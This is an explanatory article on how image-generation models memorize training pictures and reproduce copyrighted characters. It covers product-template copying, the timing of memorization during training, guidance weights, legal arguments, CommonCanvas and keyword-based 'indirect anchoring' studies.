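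Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, used this pattern to look for copies without searching the training data. They asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand sites that appear in LAION-5B, and took product categories from March 2021 snapshots of those sites, shortly before the dataset's last web crawl. This gave them 108 short phrases, such as "Beach Towel" and "Unisex T-Shirt". They put descriptions such as "Floral", "blue" or "Abstract Art" before these phrases and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

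To find the templates, the researchers removed the printed area with segmentation models, which label the regions of a picture, and searched for images whose remaining parts nearly matched. The segmentation often failed, so they also inspected the images by eye and looked for sources with Google Lens and on the shops' own pages. They identified 67 templates in all, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one.

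They compare this result with the 109 copies from 350,000 captions and conclude that their method finds copying prompts more accurately. The comparison favors them somewhat, because they chose only product phrases, tried each about 100 times, and accepted partial copies that the earlier test would have rejected. They also counted templates rather than images, so the result is not a rate per image. Even so, anyone could type these phrases, and 40 percent of them reproduced part of an existing photograph. Some of the copies appeared only once, so a search for cliques of ten would have missed them.

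The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" returned the face of a real person, though it named nobody, unlike the prompt that produced the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. Yarkoni and colleagues traced several such people to product photographs on sites such as Redbubble and Zazzle. Some faces came out distorted, but a tattoo, haircut or pose could still identify the person. As in the otter example, a user who saw one of these images would probably not realize it was copied and would assume the software had invented the person. The people pictured have an interest at stake as well as the photographer, since they had agreed to help sell shirts but not to appear in other people's generated pictures.

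Because the researchers had mostly labeled the copies themselves, they checked their labels with 70 volunteers from their personal networks. Each volunteer answered 18 or 19 questions from a collection based on 56 source pictures. Each question showed the source and two images generated from the same prompt, and asked which of the two appeared to contain copied elements, with "both" and "none" also allowed. The answers supported the researchers' labels. Since both images came from the same prompt, showing the same kind of product as the source would not have been enough to set one apart. However, the volunteers could see the source while users normally can't, so the study is not evidence that users would notice the copying.

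### Prompts that people had typed, and newer models

Yarkoni and colleagues then looked for their phrases in two public collections of real prompts. They found 12,706 matching prompts among 7.13 million from Midjourney, and 818 among 1.8 million in DiffusionDB, a collection from Stable Diffusion users. They could not check what the users had received, because the Midjourney links had expired and DiffusionDB was too large. Instead, they generated new images from 35 of the shortest matching prompts. Templates appeared for 8 of 20 Midjourney prompts and 7 of 15 DiffusionDB prompts. One of the prompts, "Walter White wall mural", names a television character, but the output also contained elements of an existing picture that the user had not mentioned.

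These 15 successes in 35 attempts are not an estimate of prevalence, and the researchers call the test preliminary. A short prompt has few words besides the product phrase to influence the image. The phrases also occur in only about 0.18 percent of the Midjourney prompts and 0.05 percent of those in DiffusionDB. If every matching prompt behaved like the short ones, about seven in 10,000 Midjourney prompts and two in 10,000 DiffusionDB prompts would produce a template in this setup. Longer prompts would probably lower those figures. Including phrases the researchers never tried would raise them, perhaps by a lot, since the researchers began with an arbitrary list of shops and were still finding templates steadily when they stopped.

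Yarkoni and colleagues also tried phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three models from 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. They found some template memorization, but less than in older models, and they give examples instead of counts. On Midjourney 6.1, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still produced images that closely resembled the source, usually with small alterations. Stable Diffusion 3.5 reproduced a recognizable pose from a beach towel advertisement, but the prompt repeated most of a long Amazon product title, so the result is weak evidence about generic prompts.

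Newer models may well copy less, and Yarkoni and colleagues note that the developer of Stable Diffusion 3.5 had taken some measures against memorization. But the phrases came from shops as they were in 2021, and the researchers selected the ones that worked on an old model. A newer model could have memorized other product photographs that these phrases would not bring up, so a fair comparison would need a new list of phrases for each model.

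### Blends, small changes and borrowed backgrounds

Many of the copied images did not match a single source cleanly. Yarkoni and colleagues describe three ways in which they departed from it.

In interpolation, an image combines parts of several training pictures. In one generated image, a T-shirt model had a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. The researchers could trace some images to two or three sources, and they speculate that others blend smaller fragments of many more. Such images are hard to classify because each part may be plainly recognizable next to its source even though the whole is not a near-copy of any one picture.

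Perturbation leaves the template almost intact but replaces an object with a similar one, such as a different lamp or plant in the same spot. Webster's observation about single denoising steps suggests this may happen because the first step already fixes the layout, so later steps can change only details.

Leakage occurs when a template for one product appears in an image of another. For example, a background used for T-shirts appeared behind a tank top. Such cases are easy to misread because shops reuse photographs. A real website may show the same room behind tapestries and canvas prints, in which case the model has just learned what was there. Related products also share templates. Duvet covers, comforters and throw blankets form one group, and picnic blankets and beach towels form another because sellers list them together.

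To separate leakage from reuse, the researchers created their own templates. They photographed a coffee mug in three places in their laboratory, pasted crude patterns over it, and trained Stable Diffusion further on the results. The model reproduced the photographs exactly, apart from the pattern, and also showed all three kinds of departure, which were blends, small changes and copied objects. When the researchers repeated the experiment with realistic product pictures made in Photoshop, the model produced no exact templates but still showed all three departures.

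When asked for a tea cup, this second model produced a background that resembled those of the coffee mugs, although no training picture in the experiment had shown a tea cup. It showed the cups from above, an angle absent from the mug pictures. This is good evidence that leakage can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in a model trained on billions of pictures, where three photographs would be a tiny part of the data.

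### When a model begins to copy

The training loss rewards copying, yet Stable Diffusion returned only a small fraction of even its most duplicated pictures. The best current explanation is that training usually ends too early for general copying to set in. To see why, it helps to know what a perfect network would do. Given a noisy picture $x_t$ and $n$ training pictures $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, its best guess at the original would be a weighted average:

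$$\hat x_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x^{(i)},\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\big\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1, and training pictures close to the noisy one get the largest weights. As the noise disappears, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ approaches zero, a single picture gets nearly all the weight, and the generator produces a copy of it. A picture that occurs ten times in the training set gets ten times the weight. In a model with captions, the average would include only pictures whose caption equals the prompt, so a unique caption would always return its own picture. Real generators are evidently far from this ideal, since none of the captions that Somepalli and colleagues tried returned its own picture.

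Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied how a network approaches that solution. They trained small diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 grayscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels, and generated 10,000 new faces at various points in training. They counted a generated face as memorized if, on average, its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Two times turned out to matter:

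$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\propto\frac{1}{W},\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\propto\frac{n}{W}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of training steps until the faces look good, $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the number until copies appear, and $W$ is the width of the network, which determines its number of parameters. In a network with 4 million parameters, quality leveled off after about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of faces in the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training face, which means 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Between those two points, the model generated good faces that were new.

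Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which networks learn. A network first learns smooth patterns that any large sample of faces would share. The perfect solution also depends sharply on the exact position of each training picture, and it becomes more irregular as pictures are added, so the network needs longer to fit it. The delay still grew with $n$ when the researchers used every picture in every step, so it doesn't arise only because each picture comes up less often in a larger set. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, the network can't represent all the individual pictures, and copying never starts.

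The theory thus predicts that more data delays copying, while longer training and larger models make it more likely. Other experiments are consistent with this. Somepalli and colleagues had already found copying in most outputs of a model trained on 300 faces, occasional copying with 3,000, and no exact copies with the full set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same proportional relation between dataset size and the onset of memorization. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) finds a nearly proportional relation in both diffusion and GPT-type models, though GPT-type models start to memorize sooner.

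In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and also found that copying began later with larger datasets and sooner with larger models. They consider the question of why large generators don't memorize "largely resolved". They conjecture that most practical datasets are so large that copying would begin only after any reasonable training budget had run out. If the 300 steps per picture held for the 160 million pictures that Nasr and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion, copying would begin after 48 billion steps. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the face models were tiny, had no captions, and were trained differently from the usual method, which reaches both times in far fewer steps.

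The theory explains why generators don't copy everything, but Stable Diffusion does copy some pictures. A single onset time for a whole dataset is a poor guide to when a model starts copying a picture that occurs in it hundreds of times. The face experiment could not have detected copies of duplicated pictures, because the nearest and second-nearest training pictures would be equally far from the generated one. Somepalli and colleagues suspected that Stable Diffusion was trained long enough to overfit part of its data, even if not all of it.

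*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) supports the idea that models start reproducing different training items at different times. In the experiments, models reproduced common kinds of items earlier than rare ones, even though every item was unique. They also memorized parts of items before they reproduced any item in full. If the same holds for large image generators, a model would learn a living room that appears behind a thousand designs long before it could reproduce any one of the listings.

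## Why a character can be reproduced without copying any one picture

A model can learn a famous character for much the same reason that it can learn one photograph of a living room used behind a thousand printed designs. In both cases, one thing stays the same while everything around it changes. The character, though, is also drawn differently from picture to picture. Mario may be running, driving a kart or smiling on a lunchbox, in pixel art, in 3D or in a fan's drawing, and hardly any two pictures of him match pixel by pixel. They share only a handful of features and their arrangement, such as a red cap with an M on the front and a moustache under a round nose.

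### The character as a learned concept

Each training picture shifts the network's weights slightly. As a simplification, suppose the shift from picture $i$ of Mario has two parts. One part, $g$, comes from his features and is the same for every picture. The other, $r_i$, comes from that picture's pose, background and drawing style. After $n$ pictures, the total shift is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g+r_i)=n\,g+\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

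If the $r_i$ are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. After 10,000 pictures, the shared part is 10,000 times as large as after one picture, but the leftover part is only about 100 times as large. In a real network, the shifts change during training, and the leftovers are somewhat related, since many pictures show Mario jumping. Still, the sum suggests how a model can learn the cap and moustache thoroughly without being able to reproduce any single picture.

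The model also learns poses and settings from pictures of other people and things, and it can combine them with the character. This is presumably how DALL·E 3 generated an image of Darth Vader on a bicycle in Telford.

Pictures of Mario have his appearance in common, and copyright protects that appearance, so a model can learn protected material from what the pictures share. With other subjects, learning what many pictures have in common usually favors copyright owners. For example, a model trained on thousands of lighthouse photographs learns about towers, lamps and coastlines, which nobody owns. It loses most of the framing and lighting that each photographer chose, which copyright protects.

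The legal scholar Matthew Sag named this difficulty the "Snoopy problem" in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), after the beagle from the comic strip *Peanuts*. His web page *Copyright and AI Training* describes it as generative models' tendency to memorize and reproduce distinctive protected characters. Sag argues that the risk is higher when copyright protects a work more abstractly. Anyone can photograph other beagles without infringing the copyright in one beagle photograph, but the copyright in Snoopy covers him on his doghouse, at his typewriter and in poses his creator never drew, so a model has many more ways to infringe it.

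The problem should be worst for characters who are both famous and consistent in appearance. With a dozen pictures of a little-known webcomic hero, the shared part of the shift is only 12 times as large as with one picture, and the leftover part is about 3.5 times as large, so the hero's features stand out from the rest much less than a famous character's would.

### How guidance turns a likely character into a near-certain one

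A generic prompt usually fits several kinds of picture, and a model that sampled each kind in proportion to how well it fits would return a mixture. Classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the prompt's effect on each noise prediction, shifts the mixture heavily toward the kinds that fit best.

Suppose a training set contains two equally common kinds of picture, Mario and other video game plumbers. A picture of Mario fits the words "videogame plumber" with probability 0.3, meaning that 30 percent of such pictures have a caption with those words. For the other plumbers, the probability is 0.1. Ordinary conditioning, by Bayes' rule, gives

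$$P(\text{Mario}\mid\text{words})=\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1}=0.75$$

Guidance with weight $w$ acts roughly as if the fit were raised to the power $w$:

$$P_w(\text{Mario}\mid\text{words})=\frac{0.5\times0.3^{\,w}}{0.5\times0.3^{\,w}+0.5\times0.1^{\,w}}=\frac{3^w}{3^w+1}$$

At weight 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, Mario's advantage grows from three to one to nearly 3,800 to one. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a training set in which only one plumber in ten is Mario.

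| Guidance weight | Mario's share of outputs, both kinds equally common | Mario's share of outputs, one plumber in ten is Mario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary conditioning) | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% |
| 7.5 | 99.97% | 99.8% |

Mario can dominate the output even when he is less common than other plumbers, because the rule raises only his fit to the prompt to a power, not how common he is. If he and the other plumbers are equally common and a user gets four images at a time, ordinary conditioning would return four Marios on about 32 percent of tries, so the user would usually see at least one other plumber. At weight 7.5, all four would show Mario on 99.9 percent of tries.

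Guidance favors characters that better fit the words of the prompt, whether or not they are famous. If the words fitted the other plumbers three times better than they fitted Mario, a guidance weight of 3 would cut his share from 25 percent to under 4 percent.

The power rule comes from the guidance formula. The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt corresponds to the direction in which the noisy picture $x_t$ would fit the prompt $c$ better. Multiplying that direction by $w$ has the same effect as raising the fit to the power $w$:

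$$\nabla\log p(x_t)+w\,\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log\big[p(x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)^w\big]$$

Here $\nabla$ denotes the direction of steepest increase as the picture changes. Real guidance only approximates the rule for finished pictures, because the program applies the rule separately at each noise level. Early on, the noise hides whether the figure will be Mario, so the fit of the noisy picture is an average over both kinds, which is 0.2 in the example. Guidance cubes this average and gets 0.008, whereas the exact rule would average the two cubes, 0.027 and 0.001, and get 0.014. These errors accumulate over the steps, and the network's predictions are also imperfect. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate only the direction of the effect and aren't rates for any actual generator.

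### Memorization without infringement, and the reverse

In describing the Snoopy problem, Sag uses "memorize" more loosely than Cooper and Grimmelmann, who require a near-exact copy of a specific training item. Their stricter definition is useful here because it shows that memorization and infringement are separate questions. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and they give examples of all four combinations of the two, including cases with only one or neither.

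| | Likely to infringe | Unlikely to infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact copy of a training item | A photograph with the same pose, lighting, background and framing | A stock mannequin or a standard shop image of a computer screen |
| No particular item copied | Super Mario in a new pose or style | A video game plumber with a different design |

"Likely" is as far as the table can go, since a defense such as fair use may excuse any of these copies.

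The difference between the two columns depends on how much of a work is the creator's own expression. Courts first set aside facts, ideas and features that are standard for a genre. A work with little left gets "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copies. Haviv and colleagues put ordinary product photographs in this group. Protection is "thick" when a lot remains, and it extends to versions that differ in many details. Fictional characters usually get thick protection, which is why Mario can appear in the table without a copied picture. A rewritten story can similarly infringe by keeping a novel's distinctive characters and plot, even if it doesn't repeat the novel's sentences.

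The case for the lower left cell is legally sound, but the illustration is less certain. Haviv and colleagues generated their Mario variations with a Google image model and say that, to their knowledge, none is in the training data. Nobody outside Google can check this because the company has not published that data. The general point doesn't depend on those images, since a character in a pose that a user has just invented can hardly be a copy of one existing picture.

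The upper right cell is the most doubtful. The mannequins and screens come from the product templates that Yarkoni and colleagues found, and Haviv and colleagues suggest that such images have "arguably" become functional and generic. But even thin protection forbids near-identical copying, and a memorized template is a near-identical copy. The argument works only if the photograph has lost its protection altogether. In support, Haviv and colleagues cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021) as a ruling that a software interface was unprotected, but the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the interface and held that Google's use was fair. A phone number or a bare fact would be a safer example of memorized material that copyright doesn't cover.

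Haviv and colleagues argue that popularity alone does not remove protection from a distinctive character, so Mario would remain protected even though he is the first plumber that comes to mind. They also propose using generative models to measure originality, on the theory that a model's tendency to fall back on one memorized form indicates generic material. But a model that draws Mario for every plumber also falls back on one form, and that form is protected expression. The test would therefore need to distinguish generic material from famous protected characters.

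### Whether the model itself contains a copy

A model that can produce Mario in any pose might seem to contain a copy of him. The closest argument for this in the legal literature comes from Cooper and Grimmelmann, who hold that a model that has memorized training data is a copy of that data as copyright law defines the term. The US statute defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which it can be perceived or reproduced, directly or with the aid of a machine. On this view, a disk that holds the weights is such an object, and the generator is the machine. Haviv and colleagues report that a Munich court has adopted the same view in a case that GEMA, a German music-rights society, brought against OpenAI.

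The argument concerns specific training items, so it does not cover characters as it stands. It can be extended to them if the character itself counts as the protected work. Weights from which a program can draw the character would then seem to fit the statute's definition, whether or not they hold a particular drawing of it.

Haviv and colleagues reject even the narrower claim. They accept that weights carry information about training data, but deny that information alone makes a copy. An encrypted PDF contains as much information as a readable one, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy of the text. Researchers have also reconstructed pictures people were viewing from scans of their brain activity, and few would say that the brain held a copy. In both the brain studies and the extraction studies, the researchers supply prior knowledge and considerable effort. Haviv and colleagues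 note that one group extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a language model by prompting it with other passages from the book.

This objection is strongest when the prompt supplies much of the answer. Cooper (2026) makes a related point about text in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. If a user gives a chatbot the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and tells it to repeat the sentence, the reply is not evidence of memorization. Similarly, a picture of Mario reveals less about the model if the prompt described his clothes.

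The objection is much weaker when the prompt is generic. The words "videogame, plumber" don't describe the cap or the moustache, so the model must have retained that design in some form. In the PDF comparison, the key is two ordinary words that anyone might type.

That still doesn't settle whether the weights are legally a copy of the character. Some scholars whom Haviv and colleagues cite hold that technical copying inside a machine does not use a work as expression, because it communicates nothing to anyone. If the weights are a copy of Mario, a developer who publishes them may infringe copyright even if no user ever generates him; otherwise, infringement depends on the model's outputs. Haviv and colleagues prefer to judge the outputs, which is also easier because nobody can yet read a character's design from the weights.

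### Spider-Man from openly licensed photographs

CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, comes close to testing whether leaving unlicensed pictures out of the training data keeps a model from learning to draw a character. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained the models on about 70 million images that Flickr users had released under Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. The licenses for about 26 million of those images allowed commercial use.

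*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) nonetheless reports recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Mickey Mouse, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants from one of these models, CommonCanvas-XL-C. Every prompt named the character. Two were just "Spider Man" and "DarthVader", and others added a phrase such as "full body". The result therefore shows what the model can draw on request, but doesn't test what a user would get from a generic prompt.

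Alkhatib and colleagues show one image per prompt and don't say how many others they tried, so their results don't show how often the model reproduces the character. They used guidance weights between 10 and 20, and different random starting points for different prompts. High guidance magnifies small differences in how well an image fits the prompt, so it would probably help reproduce a character the model had learned only weakly.

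They write that the characters "plausibly" come from licensed training images that contain some of the same features. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Cooper, Grimmelmann and others, had already made the same point about Mickey Mouse. It traces him to personal photographs, for example from Disney World, and adds that a search for copyrighted images could also miss photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. A visitor who photographs a costumed performer can license the photograph but not Disney's rights in the character.

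Alkhatib and colleagues write that the training data contains no copyrighted imagery of these characters. This seems to conflict with their own figures, which show a "dataset instance" of each character next to the generated images. The claim makes sense only if it means that the data contains no official artwork. A model that learns shared features may learn a character nearly as well from images of a few thousand people in the same costume as from official artwork.

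The text encoder is another possible source. Only the part of CommonCanvas that removes noise was trained from scratch on the licensed images. To turn prompts into vectors, the model uses OpenCLIP, an encoder that other developers had trained to match pictures with captions from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. That training data would have included Spider-Man many times. Few of the Flickr images had usable captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues generated new ones with BLIP-2, a captioning model that had also been trained on LAION.

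Some evidence suggests that the encoder alone isn't enough. Gokaslan and colleagues gave the prompt "an image of elsa from frozen" to Stable Diffusion 2 and to a smaller CommonCanvas model, both of which use OpenCLIP. Stable Diffusion 2 drew the Disney character, but CommonCanvas did not. The Flickr collection was about a decade old by 2024, and *Frozen* came out in late 2013, so it could have included few photographs of children dressed as Elsa. Spider-Man and Darth Vader costumes had been around for decades. The comparison fits the costume explanation well, but it rests on single images, and the two models were trained on different captions as well as different pictures.

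The encoder probably helps connect the name with the costume. BLIP-2 often leaves names out. It described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and Gokaslan and colleagues expected such captions to keep the model from learning Snoopy. If BLIP-2 described Spider-Man only as a man in a red and blue suit, the image network would have been trained without his name. But OpenCLIP may give "Spider Man" a vector close to that of the description, in which case the name would lead the network to draw the costume. BLIP-2 may also have included the name in some captions. Gokaslan and colleagues published the captions, so a text search could show how often it did, but Alkhatib and colleagues report no such search.

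A cleaner test would retrain the model on the same pictures with an encoder that was never trained on images. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a similar model built for a different purpose, to keep knowledge of art out of an image generator. The model used BERT, an encoder trained only on text, and a training set of only photographs. The photographs still contained art, in tapestries, logos and sculptures. Art appeared in 315 of 10,000 images inspected before filtering and in 72 of 10,000 after. At the lower rate, a collection the size of the commercially licensed Flickr set would contain about 190,000 pictures with incidental art. The rate comes from a different collection, and most of the art would not be a famous character, but the estimate suggests how much a license check or a photographs-only rule can let through.

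CommonCanvas also offers a little evidence on prompts without names. Gokaslan and colleagues prompted a model trained on the larger image set with "ice princess", "a teenage wizard with round glasses" and an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora. Some results resembled Elsa, Harry Potter and Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones, though less closely than the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2. The paper again gives no counts, and the wizard prompt already includes Harry Potter's round glasses. Even so, training on licensed data seems to have weakened the likenesses without removing them.

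These results weaken one defense a developer could raise if accused of copying Spider-Man. The developer could train a second model without Marvel's pictures, show that it still draws him, and argue that Marvel's pictures did not cause the first model's output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* calls this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because the second model may have learned from other copies or derivative works. Cohen's clean-room test requires removing those too, which would mean finding every Spider-Man costume, toy and lunchbox in tens of millions of photographs.

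## Indirect anchoring: characters produced from keywords and descriptions

CommonCanvas drew something like Elsa when asked for an "ice princess", but single images can't show how often a prompt without a name leads to a protected character. Legal scholars had noted that this could happen but hadn't tested it systematically, so He and colleagues set out to measure how often it does. They distinguish character name anchoring, where the prompt contains the name, from indirect anchoring, where it contains keywords or a description but not the name. An anchor is any word or phrase that makes a model likely to produce a particular character, such as "Mario" or possibly "plumber".

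### Fifty characters and two scores

Their test suite, CopyCat, contains 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries. Many belong to Disney, but the list also includes Pikachu, Doraemon, Sonic and Astro Boy. Most experiments used Playground v2.5, a publicly downloadable image generator that He and colleagues chose for its image quality. They also tested three other open image models (Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF), the commercial DALL·E 3, and VideoFusion, which generates short videos from text.

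The main score, DETECT, is a count of recognized characters:

$$\mathrm{DETECT}(f,p,m)=\sum_{C\in\mathcal{D}} d\big(C,\;f_{p,m}(C)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of 50 characters, $f$ is the generator, $p$ is the prompt and $m$ is the safeguard, if any. The image for character $C$ is $f_{p,m}(C)$, and $d$ equals 1 if a judge recognizes $C$ in it and 0 otherwise. The score therefore runs from 0 to 50.

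A generator could score zero by returning random noise, which would be no use to anybody. The second score, CONS, checks whether the image still shows the general kind of thing the user wanted:

$$\mathrm{CONS}(f,p,m)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal{D}} P\big(\text{“Yes”}\;\big|\;f_{p,m}(C),\,s(C)\big)$$

$s(C)$ is a generic phrase for each character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. $P$ is the probability that a separate image-reading model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows $s(C)$. Playground v2.5 had a CONS score of about 0.74 when the prompts were correctly spelled names and 0.33 when three letters in each name were wrong. CONS is mainly useful for comparing safeguards, and DETECT is the relevant score for a generator without any.

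DETECT used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge whether an image showed a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six members of the research team labeled 200 generated images of 20 characters, and GPT-4V's answers matched their majority verdict on 82.5 percent of the images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65, slightly below the level the six people mostly reached with one another. Naming the expected character in the question lowered GPT-4V's accuracy to 69 percent, so He and colleagues left the name out. On 50 additional characters, its accuracy was 80 percent.

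At 82.5 percent accuracy, the judge would get eight or nine images in a set of 50 wrong. False alarms and missed characters partly cancel in a total, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how much. He and colleagues argue that the errors are too few to change their ranking of methods, which is plausible for large differences, but differences of two or three characters mean little.

DETECT also doesn't distinguish between versions of a character. It could count a picture as Mickey Mouse whether it showed the *Steamboat Willie* version, which has no white gloves and is in the public domain, or the familiar gloved version, which is not in the public domain.

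### Searching for anchors

In the first of the search's two stages, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 50 keywords that described each character's appearance or were closely related to the character. They separately asked for descriptions of about 60 words, short enough for the text encoders in Stable Diffusion models. They told GPT-4 not to name the character in the descriptions. They gave no such instruction for the keywords, although the keyword prompts were also meant to be free of names.

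The second stage ranked the keywords, mainly in two ways. One ranking measured how similar a word looks to the generator's own text encoder:

$$s_{\text{emb}}(w)=\frac{g(C)\cdot g(w)}{\|g(C)\|\;\|g(w)\|}$$

Here $g(C)$ and $g(w)$ are the encoder's vectors for the name and the keyword, averaged over their tokens. The score is near 1 if the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Since the image network receives only vectors, a keyword whose vector is close to that of "Mario" might have much the same effect as the name.

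The other ranking was a simple count:

$$s_{\text{co}}(w)=\text{number of texts that contain both } C \text{ and } w$$

He and colleagues counted co-occurrences in the captions of LAION-2B and in three large text-only collections. As a baseline, they had the language model choose the best keywords.

A raw count favors words that are common everywhere. Suppose "hat" appears in 30,000 captions that mention Mario and 10 million captions in all, while "plumber" appears in 5,000 and 50,000. The count would rank "hat" higher, although only 0.3 percent of captions containing "hat" mention Mario, compared with 10 percent for "plumber". Dividing each count by the word's total frequency would better measure how closely the word is tied to one character. GPT-4 had already limited the candidates to words with some connection to the character, which reduces the problem.

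### How many characters appeared without their names

Playground v2.5 produced about 30 of the 50 characters, or 60 percent, when prompted with their names. The following table compares this with other prompts on the same model, all without a safeguard. Figures with a decimal are averages over repeated runs.

| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 |
| Name with one wrong letter | 8 |
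| Name with three wrong letters | 1 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 |
| 5 keywords with the most LAION co-occurrences | 19.7 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 |

Five well-chosen keywords produced nearly as many characters as a paragraph-long description. With 20 keywords, both the LAION ranking and the encoder ranking produced more characters than the descriptions did, and 50 keywords were about as effective as the name itself. Producing 20 of the 50 characters is a stronger result than it sounds, because the model evidently couldn't draw every character even when asked for it by name, and 20 is about two-thirds of the number that names produced.

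He and colleagues put the rate for descriptions at about 48 percent, higher than the 42 percent implied by the average of 21 characters. The difference is probably because the 48 percent figure reflects favorable wording rather than a typical description. They generated 100 descriptions for each character and ranked them by similarity to the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters, or 48 percent (an appendix gives 26), and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16.

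Replacing one random letter in a character's name cut the number of characters produced surprisingly sharply, from about 30 to 8, while adding an unrelated word such as "dancing" to a correct name generally made no difference. A person would guess that "Maqio" meant Mario, but the generator had linked the character to a particular spelling. Keywords provide several cues, so a mistake in one still leaves the others.

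When prompted with names, the other open image models generated between about 25 characters (PixArt-α) and 34 (DeepFloyd IF). DALL·E 3 blocked the names but still drew some of the characters from descriptions. He and colleagues also tested prompt rewriting and negative prompts, which reduced the counts, but not to zero.

In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), who work for the insurance group Munich Re, looked for ways to reduce copying. One was to replace the character's name with a list of ten keywords. Their study is a useful check because it used the same 50 characters but relied on human judges. With no other safeguard, names and keyword lists produced a recognizable character at the following rates.

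| Model | Name | Ten keywords without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 38% |
| PixArt | 66% | 32% |

Prompting PixArt with characters' names produced a higher share of the characters in Sarna and colleagues' study than the 49 percent that He and colleagues found on PixArt-α. Sarna and colleagues used a guidance weight of 7.5, compared with 3 in the earlier study, and stronger guidance should favor a character that fits the prompt well. But the studies also differed in prompt wording, number of denoising steps and judges, so guidance may not be the reason.

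Stable Diffusion 3 was only somewhat better than its predecessor at drawing named characters, but it drew three times as many characters from keywords. This may be because it follows long lists of details more faithfully. If so, progress in following prompts could make indirect anchoring more common even if models memorized no more than before. The evidence is slight, since each rate appears to come from one image per character. A rate of 38 percent would then mean 19 of 50 images, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

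### Whether the captions are the cause

In most of the comparisons by He and colleagues, keywords from LAION captions worked better than those from text-only collections or those chosen by the language model. They attribute this to the fact that image generators are commonly trained on LAION. The result would be expected if generators learn to use any word in a caption as a cue for the picture, which the training loss allows. It clearly shows that co-occurrence in captions is a good way to find anchors, but it is much weaker evidence that the captions created them.

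Many keywords describe the character, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a prompt lists a red hat, a moustache, blue overalls and white gloves, a generator can draw each item, and the judge will recognize Mario in the result. With a long enough list, even a model trained without any images of Mario might produce something close to him. With "videogame, plumber", by contrast, the model has to supply the design. DETECT doesn't distinguish details supplied by the prompt from details supplied by the model, so the results for 20 or 50 keywords probably include both kinds.

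The connection between word and character could also come from the text encoder, as it may have in CommonCanvas. An encoder trained on captioned pictures tends to give similar vectors to words that accompany similar pictures, so the encoder ranking and the co-occurrence ranking may reflect the same pattern. If the encoder already places "plumber" near "Mario", the image network could draw Mario from "plumber" without having been trained on a caption that contains both words.

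A direct test would be to remove the word "plumber" from every caption of a Mario picture, retrain the encoder and generator, and repeat the prompt. He and colleagues examined only finished models. If Mario disappeared, the captions would be the obvious cause. If he still appeared, the result would be hard to interpret, because other routes might be enough to produce him once the word was gone from the captions. CommonCanvas drew Spider-Man even though its captions came from a program that often left out names. Alkhatib and colleagues describe a similar case with text, in which language models that had "unlearned" the Harry Potter novels could still infer a lot about the stories from open sources such as Wikipedia articles.

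### Accidental and deliberate anchors

A person could easily type "videogame, plumber" with no particular character in mind, but nobody would write the longer keyword lists for Batman or Black Panther by accident. Sarna and colleagues print both lists, which they made with the method of He and colleagues. Batman's includes "cowl", "bat-symbol" and "utility belt". Black Panther's includes "Wakanda", the fictional country he comes from, which amounts to naming the source.

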